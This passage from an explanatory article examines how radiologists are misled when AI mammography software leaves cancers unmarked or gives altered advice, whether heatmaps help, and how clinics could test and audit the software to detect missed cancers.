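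In one result that doesn't fit the others, volunteers who saw "Cancer Likely" on flagged images and no message on the rest missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. The researchers could not explain why. All the volunteers worked with messages of some kind, so the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers reflects both the help from correct messages and any harm from missing messages.

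The results still give a reason to leave unsuspicious images without a label. Like "Cancer Absent", the "normal" tag in the German PRAIM study states a conclusion about an image on which the software found nothing. Removing the tag would have a drawback, because radiologists used it to group unsuspicious examinations and read them quickly one after another.

### Heatmaps as explanations

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's output. It might help a reader notice that the AI's conclusion is based on the wrong part of the breast, or it might make a wrong conclusion look better supported.

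Pesapane's experiment with deliberately wrong advice also compared two ways of showing the AI's advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms first without AI, then with the AI's suggested category, and then with both the category and a heatmap. The rounds were at least a month apart. The researchers had shifted the AI's suggestion by one category in 30% of cases without telling the radiologists.

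| Error on altered cases | AI category only | AI category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown before the reader's own decision | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Gave up a correct first opinion after seeing wrong advice | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when heatmaps were shown. The rate fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. The most experienced still followed the wrong advice in about one in six cases.

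The statistical model suggests a smaller effect than the raw percentages. Its adjusted odds ratio for following advice shown first was 0.56, which would lower a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, rather than to the raw figure of 17.8%. The heatmaps also always came last, when the radiologists were reading the cases for the third time and had already used this AI for a full round. That experience alone may have made them more sceptical of it.

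The design may also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. The researchers altered the category, but presumably not the analysis that produced the heatmap. If so, a radiologist could see a bright patch on a tumour and notice that it contradicted a category that was too low. When an AI really misses a cancer, the heatmap is likely to be blank at that spot as well, so there is no contradiction to notice.

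Explanations helped less in a study by Jabbour and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were 61.7% accurate with systematically biased AI predictions and 63.9% accurate when such predictions came with an explanation. The difference was not significant. Pesapane advises trainees to treat a heatmap as a reason to look again and never as reassurance, since it indicates "where, not why".

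### Marking more cancers

The most direct remedy is for the software to mark more cancers. Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to consider this when setting thresholds, but additional prompts may slow reading. Their readers took nine seconds longer on cases with four or more prompts than on cases with none.

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, 700 of them have cancer and the AI fails to mark 14% of the cancers, or 98. A lower threshold that marked half of those would add prompts for 49 cancers. If a missing prompt lowers readers' sensitivity by 11 to 32 percentage points, they would find five to 16 more cancers. In the worst case, the lower threshold would increase the number of prompts on every mammogram from zero to four and add nine seconds to each reading, or 250 hours for each reader who sees them all.

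The actual increase in reading time would be lower, because many mammograms would gain only one prompt or none, and those with four prompts probably look more suspicious and would take longer to read even without AI. Most screening programmes would accept far more than 250 hours of reading to find ten cancers early.

False prompts are a stronger objection. They can lead to extra recalls, and they make correct prompts easier to dismiss. In Poller's experiment, they also made the reader worse at finding what was unmarked. In the experiment with coloured dots, the researchers compared software that marked 95% of targets and 20% of other clusters with software that marked 80% and 5%. Observers distinguished targets from other clusters about equally well with both, so the extra correct marks brought no measurable benefit when they came with extra false ones.

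### Testing the software in each clinic

Hall quotes Clauser's proposal for regular local tests, which could show whether the software still works well in a particular clinic.

A clinic would collect mammograms from its own machines, with outcomes confirmed by biopsy or several years of follow-up, and keep them separate from any images used to develop or adjust the AI. It would run the AI on this set at fixed intervals and after every software update. Because the images stay the same, staff could list each cancer that had gained or lost a mark since the last test, revealing small changes that a comparison of overall percentages could miss.

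Old images can't reveal a problem that comes from a new X-ray machine, so the clinic would also have to keep adding recent ones. This would be slow, because a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year finds perhaps 80 cancers, and an AI that misses 14% would leave only about 11 of them unmarked.

### What an audit has to record

Clauser's test would show which cancers the AI leaves unmarked, but not whether readers miss them because the mark is absent. Pesapane suggests that radiologists make a note every time they overrule the AI or it overrules them, so that after a year they know where the tool fails in their department. These notes would capture false prompts and cancers that the reader found without the AI's help. They would contain almost no omission errors, because when both the reader and the AI miss a cancer they agree, as they do on thousands of healthy women.

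To find these errors later, a clinic has to save the same information for every examination when the reading takes place:

- the software version and threshold, with the marks and scores that were on the screen
- the reader's decision and any suspicious locations before the AI's output appeared, and again afterwards
- the time at which the reader opened the output, and how long each stage took

It then has to link these records to every cancer diagnosed at that screen, at the next one or in between, and compare each tumour's position with the AI's marks and the reader's.

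If a reader marked the tumour and then withdrew the recall after the AI showed nothing, the record is strong evidence of an omission error. If the reader never marked it, the record can't show what would have happened without AI, because expecting the AI's marks may have made the reader's first search less thorough.

A clinic could answer that by hiding the AI's output for a random share of examinations and comparing how many unmarked cancers readers find in each group. With one reading per cancer, it would need about 34 unmarked cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. To detect a fall to 60%, it would need about 290 in each group. A clinic with 11 unmarked cancers a year would need about six years to detect the larger fall and more than 50 to detect the smaller one, so clinics would have to pool their records.

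Alternatively, a clinic could add old mammograms with known cancers that the AI did not mark to the daily workload under fictitious names, as Evans and colleagues did to study the effect of rarity. Several readers could then judge the same tumours, some without seeing the AI's output, and the clinic would have results within months. It would have to add the cases slowly, because readers who noticed more cancers than usual might start searching more carefully.
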